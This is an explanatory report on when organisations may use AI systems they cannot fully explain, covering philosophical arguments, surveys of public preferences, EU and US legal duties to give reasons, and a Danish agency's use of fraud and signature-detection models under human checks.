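One of Vredenburgh's examples is Kyle Behm, who applied for several low-skill jobs in 2012 and 2013. Each application included a personality test, and every employer rejected him. A friend told him he had scored "red", the lowest result. His father, a retired lawyer, used this information to file a discrimination complaint. Most applicants would not have known what to do with the score. To challenge the test, they would need to know why the employers thought it was relevant to the job.

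Vredenburgh argues that an institution should state its main rules, the reasons for them, and what people can generally do to get a better result, but need not fully explain how its model works. She also wants institutions to provide experts free of charge, much as welfare offices provide caseworkers. A lender could keep a complicated model and explain its decisions with simpler rules. General rules can be enough to expose a mistake. Once campaigners had publicised how Robodebt averaged people's income, many people could challenge their debts without knowing the details of their own case.

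How much explanation people should get depends on the setting. Vredenburgh would rule out an opaque system that imposes serious harms or decides who gets something they are entitled to, if people have no chance to understand how to meet its rules. Simpler explanations may be enough for other benefits. Refused borrowers should get more personal explanations where people need loans to pay for education, but less detail may be enough where banks use many different scoring models.

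Vredenburgh's argument fits the credit case well, because an applicant can pay off a debt or correct a false record. It fits the eye case less well, because nobody can avoid a diagnosis by learning the system's rules, and a patient most needs to know how reliable the diagnosis is and what treatments are available. But the argument would apply to other medical decisions, such as who gets a scarce kidney.

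The fourth step is the easiest to dispute. If the lender explains a black box with simplified rules, an applicant might follow them and still be refused. Vredenburgh accepts that such rules can give people a false sense of understanding and relies on free experts to deal with many of these cases.

Cordasco and Véliz argue that explanations can also reduce accuracy too much. When decision-makers have to discover what makes a good choice and cannot fix the criteria in advance, explanations that are both true and open to checking make decisions less accurate. They conclude that self-advocacy alone cannot support a general right to explanation, although legality, fairness or trust may justify one in particular settings. Credit decisions involve both fixed and discovered criteria, because a lender can decide which kinds of information it will consider but has to discover how well each predicts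 repayment.

Others are more sceptical. *No right to an explanation* argues that people have no such right in most cases. *Explanation and the Right to Explanation* recommends judging automated decisions by their outcomes, because the explanations people want may be impossible to extract from the system. This second objection has little force against the lender's interpretable model, because the rules applicants are shown are the ones the model uses. The model is still less accurate, but the lender knows by how much and can weigh 50 more wrongful refusals against what applicants gain from reasons they can use.

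### Explaining the decision instead of the system

Some philosophers think the demand for explanations is misdirected. Scott Robbins argued in 2019 that the process behind a decision does not need a justification, and that the decision itself needs one only if it could seriously affect someone. Few people minded, for example, that AlphaGo, which plays the board game Go, could not explain its moves.

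Robbins also sees a problem with asking machine learning systems for explanations. To judge an explanation, a person must already know which reasons are acceptable. Robbins thinks anyone who knows this could write those reasons into an ordinary program and would not need machine learning.

Buijsman replies that people can often recognise good reasons without being able to write down the rules. Anyone can tell whether a picture shows a cat, but defining a cat precisely enough for a computer is very hard. In the eye case, a specialist could confirm that the system has pointed to a real sign of bleeding without knowing how to program one to find it.

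Robbins is closer to right about credit, where a lender can list the reasons it considers acceptable. But the lender still needs data to determine how much each reason should count, and an interpretable model can learn this. So for credit, his argument is a better reason to avoid a black box than to stop asking for explanations.

His first point is more useful, and Buijsman develops it by looking for ways to use a black box without making the final decision depend on it:

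- For patients who may have sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, a system suggests possible diagnoses and further tests. Doctors then make the diagnosis from tests they understand.
- At a health insurer, a system automatically pays claims with high scores. Employees decide the rest without its help and can explain any rejection.
- In a Swedish breast-screening trial, one radiologist and one AI system examined each patient's images independently, and either could send her for more tests. This saved work and found more cancers than the usual two radiologists.

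A lender could copy the insurer by approving high-scoring applicants automatically and asking loan officers to decide the others. Every refusal would then come with a person's reasons. But the lender would lose the black box's extra accuracy on the difficult applications, and officers may be inclined to refuse applicants they know the system has not approved.

The eye hospital could ask a specialist to examine every patient the system flags. To help the 50 patients it missed, someone would also have to look at the photographs it had cleared, as the radiologist did in Sweden. *On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability*, a review of the medical debate, similarly finds a compelling case against black boxes that act on their own, but not against all medical AI that lacks explanations.

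### Should algorithms meet a higher standard than people?

People also struggle to explain their decisions. Zerilli, Knott and colleagues (2018), in *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making*, worry that critics hold algorithms to an unrealistically high standard because they overestimate how transparent human decisions are. People usually justify a decision by giving reasons, not by describing what happened in their brains, and Zerilli and colleagues think algorithms shouldn't have to do more.

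Hill's *Against the Double Standard Argument in AI Ethics* sets out the double standard argument in two premises. The first is that opaque AI systems are at least as transparent as human decision-makers. The second is that, if so, it is a mistake to demand that these systems be more transparent.

The first premise has some support. A loan officer may honestly say he refused someone because of her debts, without realising that her accent influenced him. Young (2022) describes research by Andrea Bonezzi and colleagues, who think people demand more transparency from algorithms partly because they wrongly believe they understand how other people decide.

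Hill rejects the second premise because AI systems and people are opaque in different ways. A doctor can often guess which photographs would confuse a colleague, but AI systems can fail in ways few people would expect, as when Tesla's driving software mistook the full moon for an orange traffic light. The second premise also leaves out the possibility that both people and algorithms should give better explanations.

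Günther and Kasirzadeh defend a double standard in *Algorithmic and human decision making*. They argue that algorithms should be more transparent than people in two kinds of situation, and that this has consequences for areas such as automated transport.

The credit case offers further reasons for a stricter standard. One model judges all 10,000 applicants, so one fault can affect them all, whereas someone refused by a prejudiced loan officer might succeed with another. The lender can also rerun the model with one detail changed, which it cannot do with an officer's judgement. Vredenburgh adds that explanations are easier to provide for algorithms, so the requirements should be at least as strict as those for human decisions.

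In the eye case, however, the hospital has reason to rely less on explanations because it can test the algorithm's accuracy more easily than a doctor's. Holding the algorithm to a stricter standard than doctors could also harm patients. If the hospital's doctors miss 100 of every 1,000 patients with the disease, rejecting a black box that misses 50 would leave more people untreated. A stricter standard for algorithms is therefore easier to defend when developers can meet it with little effort than when it leaves decisions to people who make more mistakes.

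### What people choose

In 2021 Sabine van der Veer and colleagues reported on two citizens' juries in the UK, in which members of the public weighed accuracy against explanation. Each jury had 18 members and met for five days. The jurors compared three AI systems with different levels of accuracy and explainability in four settings: diagnosing strokes, matching kidneys to transplant patients, screening job applications and choosing offenders for a rehabilitation programme.

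Jurors preferred accuracy to explanations in the two medical settings. In the other two, they valued explanations at least as much as accuracy. They thought explanations could help people improve their future chances and make it easier to find and correct bias.

In seven studies published in 2022, with 2,475 participants in total, Anne-Marie Nussberger and colleagues found that people liked interpretable AI in many settings. Participants considered interpretability more important when the stakes were high or resources were scarce, but under these same conditions they put accuracy first when they had to choose between the two. These findings are compatible, because someone can care more about both qualities as the stakes rise and still prefer accuracy.

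In *People can change, and patterns can be broken*, Bosri, Lorimer and colleagues (2026) asked 777 people in the US about trade-offs between fairness, privacy, security and accuracy in medical insurance, hiring, prison sentences and mortgages. For example, participants chose among hiring systems that ranged from one that strongly favoured brunettes but was otherwise correct to one that favoured nobody but was often wrong. The study did not test trade-offs involving explanation.

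Participants' choices depended heavily on the setting. In three of the four settings they preferred human decision-makers to automated ones, and they valued people's ability to understand context and consider things that are hard to measure. Many also considered unfair or manipulated results inaccurate. This makes the other surveys harder to interpret, because someone who votes for the "accurate" system may assume that it is also fair.

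### What these preferences can justify

The differences between settings would make sense if people value an explanation for what they can do with it. A stroke patient needs the right treatment quickly, while a rejected job applicant may want to know what to improve or whether the employer discriminated against her. The jurors' reasons fit this account, but it does not fully explain the differences. Nussberger's participants tended to put accuracy first when the stakes were high, and hiring and criminal justice can also involve high stakes. The studies also described the options differently, and the jurors had several days to think about each choice.

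The size of the accuracy gap also matters. Someone who would give up explanations to avoid 30 extra missed diagnoses per 1,000 might not do so to avoid one. Surveys also give respondents each system's accuracy, whereas a hospital may need to inspect a model to discover that its test score is misleading, as in the asthma case.

People's choices may also differ from what they say they want. The D3 Institute at Harvard describes experiments on AI loan decisions in which people avoided explanations that might reveal discrimination. Financial incentives affected how often they did this, but the effect almost vanished when the explanations contained arbitrary details instead of demographic ones. A lender's staff may therefore show little interest in explanations that applicants need.

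Hospitals can still use surveys and juries to judge whether patients are likely to accept a black box, and the results are evidence against the claim that the public always wants explanations first. They cannot show that refused applicants have no right to an explanation. Under Vredenburgh's test, an arrangement must be justifiable to each person, including those it treats badly. Most people in a survey have not recently been refused a loan because of a mistake they cannot find, so a lender should also ask people who have.

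## How do organisations decide whether to deploy a system they cannot fully explain?

Organisations that deploy a system they cannot fully explain usually limit what it can do and have staff check its output. The law rarely forbids such systems, but it often entitles people to reasons that match what the system did. The most detailed account of such a decision comes from a Danish government agency, which accepted a neural network for a task where staff could check the results at a glance, but not for detecting fraud. Limits and human checks protect people much less when nobody can quickly tell whether the output is right.

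### Explaining automated decisions in the EU

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" when a computer alone makes a decision that significantly affects them. In Austria, a mobile phone operator refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit assessment by another company, Dun & Bradstreet Austria. That company did not adequately explain its assessment, and the dispute over what the GDPR required reached the EU's highest court.

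*Automated credit assessment* (2025), a press release from the Court of Justice of the European Union, summarises the ruling. The company must describe the procedure and principles it actually applied, so that the customer can understand which personal data it used and how. Handing over the algorithm is not enough, because that is neither concise nor easy to understand. A counterfactual explanation, which describes how far different data would have changed the result, might be suitable. If the company believes that the information includes a trade secret, it must give the information to the data protection authority or a court, which decides how much the customer may see.

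The company has a legal duty to describe what it "actually applied", so its explanations must be faithful to the model. A surrogate model that only usually agrees with a black box would give some customers a false account. A counterfactual is easier to get right, because the company can check it by changing the data and running the model again.

A company may still have to explain a score when an employee makes the final decision. In 2023 the same court ruled in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency, that a score counts as an automated decision if another company "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter into or end a contract, as the law firm Arthur Cox explains in *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects*. This is why Dun & Bradstreet had to explain its score even though it was the phone company that refused the contract.

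### The AI Act and its new dates

The EU's AI Act adds duties for systems it classes as high-risk. Annex III lists many of these systems, including those that assess people's creditworthiness, screen job applicants or help decide who gets public benefits.

Article 13 of the EU AI Act requires suppliers to design high-risk systems so that the organisations using them can interpret the output, and to provide instructions that cover accuracy, limitations and known risks. Under Article 14, the staff who oversee such a system must be able to understand its limits, guard against trusting it too much, and override or stop it. Neither article requires the model itself to be interpretable.

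Neither article applies yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the rules for high-risk systems. They will apply to the uses in Annex III from 2 December 2027 and to AI in regulated products, such as medical devices, from 2 August 2028.

The delay was partly due to missing technical standards, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026. The European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025, and by October 2026 they had published only one standard, on quality management. *Unlocking the Black Box* (Pavlidis, 2024) observed that the exact methods and requirements for explaining AI systems were not yet settled, and suppliers still have no official standard for how much explanation is enough.

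Under *Article 86*, people who believe that a decision harmed their health, safety or fundamental rights have the right to ask the organisation that made it to explain the AI system's role and the main elements of the decision. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects and rely on a high-risk system from Annex III, other than one for critical infrastructure. The right covers both fully automated decisions and those that staff make with a system's help.

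It is unclear when people can first use this right. The Future of Life Institute's *Article 86*, an online copy of the text, gives the original date of 2 August 2026, which the 2026 law does not appear to have changed. But the right applies only to high-risk systems, and the amended *Article 113* delays the rules for the systems listed in Annex III until December 2027.

### Reasons for refusing credit in the United States

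In the United States, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act requires lenders to give refused applicants specific reasons, or to tell them that they can request them. This duty is in the Act itself, so the 2026 rule against disparate-impact claims did not remove it. The reasons must describe the factors the lender actually considered or scored, so it is not enough to say that an applicant's score was too low.

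Under the official commentary on the rules, a notice can contain less detail than the European court requires. It can give "length of employment" as a reason without saying how this counted against the applicant or how long would have been enough. The commentary also suggests giving no more than four reasons.

The commentary describes two ways for lenders that score applicants with points to choose the reasons. The lender can pick the factors on which the applicant scored furthest below the average of all applicants, or furthest below the average of those who only just passed. The two methods can give different reasons, as in these invented figures.

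| Factor | Refused applicant | Average of all applicants | Average of those who only just passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missed payments | 20 points | 35 | 24 |
| Length of employment | 15 points | 20 | 27 |
| Debt | 30 points | 32 | 31 |

The applicant's main problem is missed payments, where she is 15 points short when compared with all applicants. If she is compared only with those who just passed, her main problem is length of employment, where she is 12 points short. The commentary allows both methods. A black-box model has no points to compare, so its owner needs something like a feature attribution, which also depends on the choice of comparison cases.

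The table summarises who owes an explanation to whom.

| Rule | Who explains | To whom | What they explain | When it applies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR | The organisation responsible for the automated decision | The person affected | How it used their data to reach the result | Now |
| AI Act, Article 13 | The supplier | The organisation using the system | How to interpret the output, and the system's accuracy and limits | December 2027 or August 2028 |
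| AI Act, Article 14 | The supplier and the organisation using the system | Staff who oversee it | What it can and cannot do, and how to override it | December 2027 or August 2028 |
| AI Act, Article 86 | The organisation using the system | The person affected | The system's role and the main elements of the decision | Unclear, probably December 2027 in practice |
| US credit law | The lender | The refused applicant | The main reasons | Now |

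A lender can therefore use a black box under any of these rules if it can identify true reasons for individual decisions. Organisations mostly judge internally whether they can do this, and few have let researchers observe the process.

### The Danish Business Authority

*Challenges of Explaining the Behavior of Black-Box AI Systems* (Asatiani, Malo and colleagues, 2020) examines an agency that faced this decision, the Danish Business Authority, which registers companies, enforces accounting law and looks for fraud. It has about 700 employees, and its online register holds about 809,000 companies, which file some 292,000 annual reports. In 2017 it set up a Machine Learning Lab to help its case workers cope with this volume.

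The researchers held 18 interviews with 14 people between August 2018 and January 2020. They spoke to the lab's staff and to case workers who used its models. One researcher had worked at the agency and kept a diary of meetings and conversations from September 2017.

The agency divides responsibility for each system. Case workers propose a problem, and the lab builds a trial version with their help. A steering committee then decides whether to deploy the system, and an outside company builds the final version. The agency also reviews each system at set intervals and budgets for this from the start.

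Asatiani and colleagues argue that an organisation can explain a lot about a system even if nobody can follow its model. They identify six things that the organisation can explain.

| Part of the system | What people can explain | Example from the agency |
|---|---|---|
| Model | How it turns inputs into an output | The fraud model can show which factors matter most |
| Goals | What developers want it to do well | Case workers help decide whether avoiding false alarms matters more than catching every fraud |
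| Training data | What it learned from, and what is missing | Specialists checked that the labelled documents gave an accurate picture |
| Input data | Where the data come from and how good they are | Staff found that rotating photos of identity papers made a passport reader more reliable |
| Output data | Whether a person can confirm the result | Case workers look at documents that a system says are unsigned |
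| Environment | Where the system should and should not operate | A filter blocks pictures that are not documents |

This framework directs attention to faults outside the model. Robodebt, for example, used a simple formula but applied it to records that should not have been combined. However, only an explanation of the model shows how the system reached a particular answer. An organisation could document the other five parts perfectly and still be unable to tell a refused applicant what counted against her.

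### The fraud model and the signature detector

Two of the agency's systems show how it chose between models. One flags newly registered companies that may be fraudulent, and the other checks whether a company's founding documents are signed.

| | Fraud model | Signature detector |
|---|---|---|
| Input | Company register, annual reports and VAT reports | Scanned documents |
| Output | Probability of fraud | Probability that the document is signed |
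| Model | Boosted trees | Neural network |
| How staff can check it | By investigating the company | By looking at the document |

For the fraud model, the lab considered a deep neural network but rejected it as too complex to explain. A case worker who receives a warning about a company needs to know the reason for the warning, because the company's file may not settle whether the company is fraudulent. One data scientist said that explaining the algorithm's output becomes more important as the right answer gets harder for a case worker to see.

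Another data scientist concluded that for detecting signatures "you can get away with using a neural network", even though the agency can't fully explain its outputs. If a company asks why the agency rejected its document, a case worker can say that she looked and found no signature. She doesn't have to cite, in his words, "a variable 644 in the corner".

In the second case, the agency gives a true explanation of the decision that does not depend on the model, because the case worker has an independent way to reach the answer. The neural network only selects which documents she looks at.

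The agency reported that choosing explainable models had usually reduced performance very little. For fraud, boosted trees performed best of the models the lab compared. It is unclear from the published interview whether these included a deep network, so the size of any loss is unknown.

### A toy animal and a model that stops learning

An outside tester gave the signature detector a picture of a wooden toy animal, and it classified the picture as a signed document. The detector outputs three probabilities, for a handwritten signature, a digital signature and no signature, so it cannot indicate that a picture isn't a document. Because it had been trained only on documents, its output for anything else was unpredictable.

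The agency added a filter that checks whether each picture shows a document before passing it to the detector. The neural network is still as hard to understand as before, but the filter stops it from receiving pictures it was never trained to handle. Such a filter helps only with problems someone has anticipated, and an unusual document could still pass through and cause the detector to make a mistake.

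The agency also trains each model on a fixed set of data, tests it and leaves it unchanged until staff decide to retrain it. It refused to let its models learn continuously from new cases because a model that keeps learning can give different answers to the same question on different days, and may pick up a bias that was absent when staff tested it.

Leaving a model unchanged between retrainings makes its behaviour easier to trace but lets it go out of date. One case worker described a period when many bakeries committed fraud. A model trained on those cases might keep flagging bakeries after the fraudsters had moved on to flowers or computers. He wanted models that would point to kinds of fraud nobody had considered. Retraining also takes time, because data scientists and case workers have to examine recent results together and prepare new examples.

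Other controls limit the damage a bad model can do. The agency uses many small models, each with a narrow task, so that an error in one is less likely to spread. Case workers can raise or lower the score at which some models issue a warning, or "mute" a model entirely. They once muted a model whose output was useless to them, and the lab took it down for retraining. A team leader was surprised by how much the power to adjust and mute models helped staff accept them.

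### Three conditions for using a black box

From this case, Asatiani and colleagues conclude that an organisation may use a black box if it meets three conditions:

- there is very little chance that people will come to more harm because nobody understands the system;
- no law requires the organisation to explain to users how the system works;
- the organisation can keep the system's effects within strict internal limits, and people can control its output.

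The signature detector meets them fairly well. An unnecessary rejection would inconvenience a company, but a case worker confirms that the signature is missing before the agency rejects anything.

A lender would find the conditions much harder to meet. A wrong refusal can harm an applicant, the law entitles her to reasons, and a loan officer cannot tell from her file whether she would have repaid. Under the conditions, the lender could use a black box to sort scanned payslips but probably not to refuse loans. The conditions are stricter than the law, which permits a black box if the lender can give faithful reasons.

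They also give no weight to the harm to people if an organisation rejects a more accurate system, such as the extra missed cases in the earlier eye disease screening example.

### Envelopment

Envelopment means limiting an AI system's inputs, outputs and area of use so that people can use it safely without understanding it. The philosophers Luciano Floridi and Scott Robbins extended the idea from robotics, where a work envelope is the space that a robot's arm can reach. Factories often mark this space on the floor and keep people out, so the robot does not need to recognise a person in its way.

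Asatiani, Malo and colleagues (2021), in *Sociotechnical Envelopment of Artificial Intelligence*, returned to the Danish agency with this idea and three more interviews. They describe five kinds of limit that Robbins had proposed:

- Boundaries limit where a system works. A robot vacuum cleaner that stays indoors does not need to avoid puddles.
- Limits on training data keep out examples that are biased or irrelevant to the task.
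- Limits on inputs keep out poor or poorly understood sources of data.
- Limits on outputs rule out some actions. The designers of a driverless car can prevent it from speeding, even when speeding would be useful.
- Limits on function rule out some purposes. A home assistant might do only a few household tasks, to protect privacy.

The agency used all of these except limits on function, which nobody discussed in the interviews. Asatiani and colleagues think this is because Danish law already fixes the purpose of each system.

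They mainly add that people have to build and maintain these limits. The filter for toy animals is software, but it also changed the order in which the agency processes documents. Retraining depends on case workers noticing that fraud has changed. A limit that nobody updates will gradually stop fitting the cases the system receives.

According to Asatiani and colleagues, envelopment lets an organisation choose from a wider range of models without taking excessive risks. It does not make a model easier to explain, and they still advise organisations to look hard for an accurate interpretable model first, citing Rudin's argument that one often exists.

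This advice matters because a system can be wrong about cases well within its limits. For example, the pneumonia model rated patients with asthma as low-risk. No boundary or input filter would have prevented this error. Researchers found it by reading the model, which is impossible with a black box.

### How far the Danish evidence goes

Asatiani and colleagues studied one agency, which they chose partly because it was already good at using AI and committed to explaining it. Most of their evidence is what its staff told them. They did not interview anyone who had registered a company or been suspected of fraud. A senior manager at the agency helped arrange the early interviews, and the agency paid half the cost of one researcher's doctorate.

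To guard against a one-sided account, the researchers interviewed everyone in the lab, looked at project records and checked the agency's code to see which model each project used. Their description of the systems is therefore fairly reliable. The evidence does not show how well the systems worked, because neither article reports how many frauds the agency missed, how often it suspected honest companies, or how many mistakes case workers caught. The researchers also say they could not examine the long-term effects of envelopment.

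The two models also differ less than they appear to. The agency called its fraud model explainable, but the model uses boosted trees, which most researchers consider a black box. The 2021 article itself says that boosting makes a decision tree's behaviour much harder to explain.

The agency seems to have meant that the lab could tell case workers which factors mattered most. That is a post-hoc explanation, and similar methods exist for neural networks. So the lab chose between two black boxes and preferred the one it found easier to describe. The lab could also have tested an explainable boosting machine, which a case worker can read directly.

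The agency may also have relied too heavily on having a person make the final decision. A team leader said the agency may have to go to court to defend a decision to dissolve a company. He thought the law required only the human decision-maker's reasons, because a person always makes that decision, though the agency also wanted to be able to explain the model's part. The later SCHUFA ruling makes that assumption riskier when a score concerns an individual, such as a sole trader.

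### When nobody can check the answer at a glance

Even with signatures, checking protects the agency mainly against flagging signed documents as unsigned. Case workers check the documents that the detector flags as unsigned or classifies with low confidence. Suppose, hypothetically, that 100 of 1,000 documents are unsigned. The detector correctly flags 90 of them, classifies six with low confidence and accepts four as signed with high confidence. It also wrongly flags 20 signed documents.

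Case workers examine the 110 flagged documents and the six uncertain ones, and correct all 20 false alarms. But they don't examine the four unsigned documents that the detector accepted. The toy animal was a mistake of this kind, and a tester found it by trying to fool the system.

The agency could estimate the number of such mistakes by checking a random sample of accepted documents. If 1% of them were unsigned, the chance of finding at least one in a sample of 300 would be

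1 − 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 95%.

This would take a few hours, since each document needs only a glance.

Predictions of fraud are much harder to check. Suppose 20 of 1,000 new companies are fraudulent, and the model flags 40 companies, including 12 of the fraudulent ones. Case workers have to investigate all 40 to find the 12. An investigation that finds nothing does not prove that a company is honest, so the case workers may never know how many flags were false. To look for the eight frauds the model missed, they would have to investigate companies that nobody suspects.

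If an explanation shows that the model flagged a case because of unusual VAT reports, a case worker can examine those reports first. But that reason may accurately describe the model and still be poor evidence of fraud, and seeing it may make case workers more likely to rely too heavily on the model.

The agency's bankruptcy model is even harder to judge. It predicts which companies will get into trouble so that advisers can help them. If a company gets help and survives, the warning may have been right, but it will look like a mistake in the records. The advisers work outside the agency, which does not accept responsibility for what they do with the predictions.

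A 2022 study by Sarah Lebovitz, Hila Lifshitz-Assaf and Natalia Levina suggests that experts cannot always make up for an AI system's lack of explanation. The radiologists they studied, at a large US hospital, used AI tools to diagnose lung and breast cancer and to assess children's bone age. The tools' results often differed from the doctors' opinions, with no reasons given, which made the doctors less certain. Only those diagnosing lung cancer regularly used the results in their final judgement, after taking time to work out possible reasons for the difference. The others mostly kept their own opinion, so the hospital gained little from the tools.

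The same year, after reviewing 41 policies that call for human oversight of government algorithms, Ben Green argued more broadly that people are mostly unable to provide the oversight these policies expect. He also argued that involving a person can make a flawed system look acceptable. He proposed that an agency should have to justify using an algorithm at all and show evidence that its planned oversight works before deploying it.

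For the fraud model, the agency can say that a person checks every case, but without a test it can't say that the checks catch mistakes. It could give case workers a set of warnings about companies whose history it already knows, including some wrong warnings, and count how many of the wrong ones they reject. It could then compare staff who see the model's reasons with staff who see only its warnings.

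### What financial supervisors ask for

Banks face this problem more often than most organisations. In guidance issued in 2011, US supervisors asked banks to have knowledgeable people, independent of a model's developers, challenge its assumptions and compare its predictions with what happened. Under the guidance, a bank that cannot see inside a model it has bought should rely more on changing the inputs to see how the output responds, and on comparing the model with others.

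In 2023 the European Banking Authority dealt directly with the trade-off in its advice to banks that use machine learning to calculate how much capital they need. It said they should avoid unnecessary complexity unless it significantly improves prediction. A bank following this advice has to compare its black box with a simpler model. The Danish agency's published account does not show that the agency made this comparison for its fraud work.

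Fernando Pérez-Cruz and colleagues at the Financial Stability Institute, part of the Bank for International Settlements, reviewed guidance on model risk in 2025 and found that few national authorities had issued specific rules. Many of these rules never mention explainability, but imply it by requiring that each model be documented, validated and reviewed, which would be difficult for a complex AI model.

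They suggest that supervisors may need to accept less explainable models that perform better, provided that banks manage the risks. Where banks use complex models to calculate capital, supervisors could restrict them to certain kinds of loan or set an output floor. Suppose a standard formula requires €100 million of capital and the floor is 72.5% of that. A black-box model could then lower the requirement to no less than €72.5 million, however safe it rated the loans. The floor is a form of envelopment, since it limits the harm from a mistake without anyone having to understand the model.

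An output floor protects the bank's depositors and the financial system. It would not help a borrower whom the model wrongly rated as risky, because it limits the total rather than individual scores. Supervisors' capital rules therefore cannot replace a duty to give applicants reasons.

Buying a model from another company makes explanations harder to obtain. According to World Commerce Review's *Regulating AI in the financial sector*, some countries have begun to supervise these suppliers directly, but most still rely on banks to manage the risk. A bank may then have to answer for a model whose supplier will not reveal how it works. Before signing the contract, the bank can protect itself by requiring access for testing, notice of changes and enough detail to explain decisions.

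### What other organisations do

A 2024 survey by the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority suggests that many firms use AI they only partly understand. Of the 118 UK financial firms that replied, 75% were using AI. Some 46% reported only a partial understanding of the AI they used, while 34% reported a complete one. The regulators linked this partial understanding to models from outside suppliers, which accounted for a third of all uses.

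The firms appeared to compensate by limiting what AI could decide. Just over half of the uses involved some automated decision-making, but only 2% were fully autonomous. Most firms also used explanation methods, usually measures of how important each input was. The firms reported this themselves, and in uses counted as partly automated, staff may still approve nearly everything the system suggests.

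*Beyond the black box* (Solaimani and Long, 2025) presents a framework that financial firms can use to judge their own progress on transparency, interpretability and accountability, with procedures and tools they can adopt in stages. The experts interviewed for the study said that firms should deal with all three together, introduce changes gradually and apply them consistently. The interviews did not measure whether firms that follow this advice make better decisions about which systems to deploy.

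The Danish case mostly takes for granted who answers for a system. At the Danish agency, case workers answer for whether a model works correctly, the steering committee decides whether to use it, and an outside company maintains it. An explanation is of little use to someone with a complaint if each of these parties can refer the complaint to another.

### Systems built on language models

Language models are harder to limit in the Danish way because they accept and can produce almost any text. They are also among the least explainable systems that organisations use, and the reasons they give for an answer may not reflect how they produced it.

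Organisations have mostly responded with restrictions and human checks. When the Monetary Authority of Singapore reviewed a group of banks in 2024, it found that they generally used generative AI to help staff rather than to interact directly with customers.

A December 2025 study by Melissa Pan and colleagues found a similar pattern in AI agents, which carry out tasks in several steps. They surveyed 306 people who build or work with agents and examined 20 cases in more detail. In 68% of the systems already in use, the agent took at most ten steps before a person had to intervene. In 74%, developers relied mainly on people to judge the results. Developers struggled most with making agents reliable, partly because it is hard to tell whether an agent has done its task correctly.

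These results describe systems from 2025, and agents can now work for much longer without help. The limits are therefore a greater drawback, because an organisation that stops an agent every ten steps loses much of the benefit. Checking is also harder, since a reviewer who sees only the finished work has more to examine.

The Danish rule of thumb still helps in choosing tasks. A lender could ask a language model to find an applicant's income in her payslips and mark the line it used. A loan officer can check the figure against the payslip in seconds, and the lender can then enter the figure into an interpretable scorecard. If the lender instead asks the model whether to grant the loan, the officer has nothing to check the answer against.

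Other tasks are harder to check than they seem. A summary of a customer's complaint may contain nothing false but leave out the most important point, which a reviewer can discover only by reading the complaint. If staff have to do that every time, the summary saves them little work. The lender could instead have staff check a random sample of summaries against the full complaints, and keep using the system only if serious omissions are rare.

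A lender that rents a language model also needs to know when the model changes. Suppliers regularly replace their models with new versions, so the same payslip may give a different result next month. The Danish agency avoided this by deciding for itself when to retrain its model. A lender can get nearly the same control by using a fixed version for as long as the supplier offers it and repeating its tests before moving to the next one.
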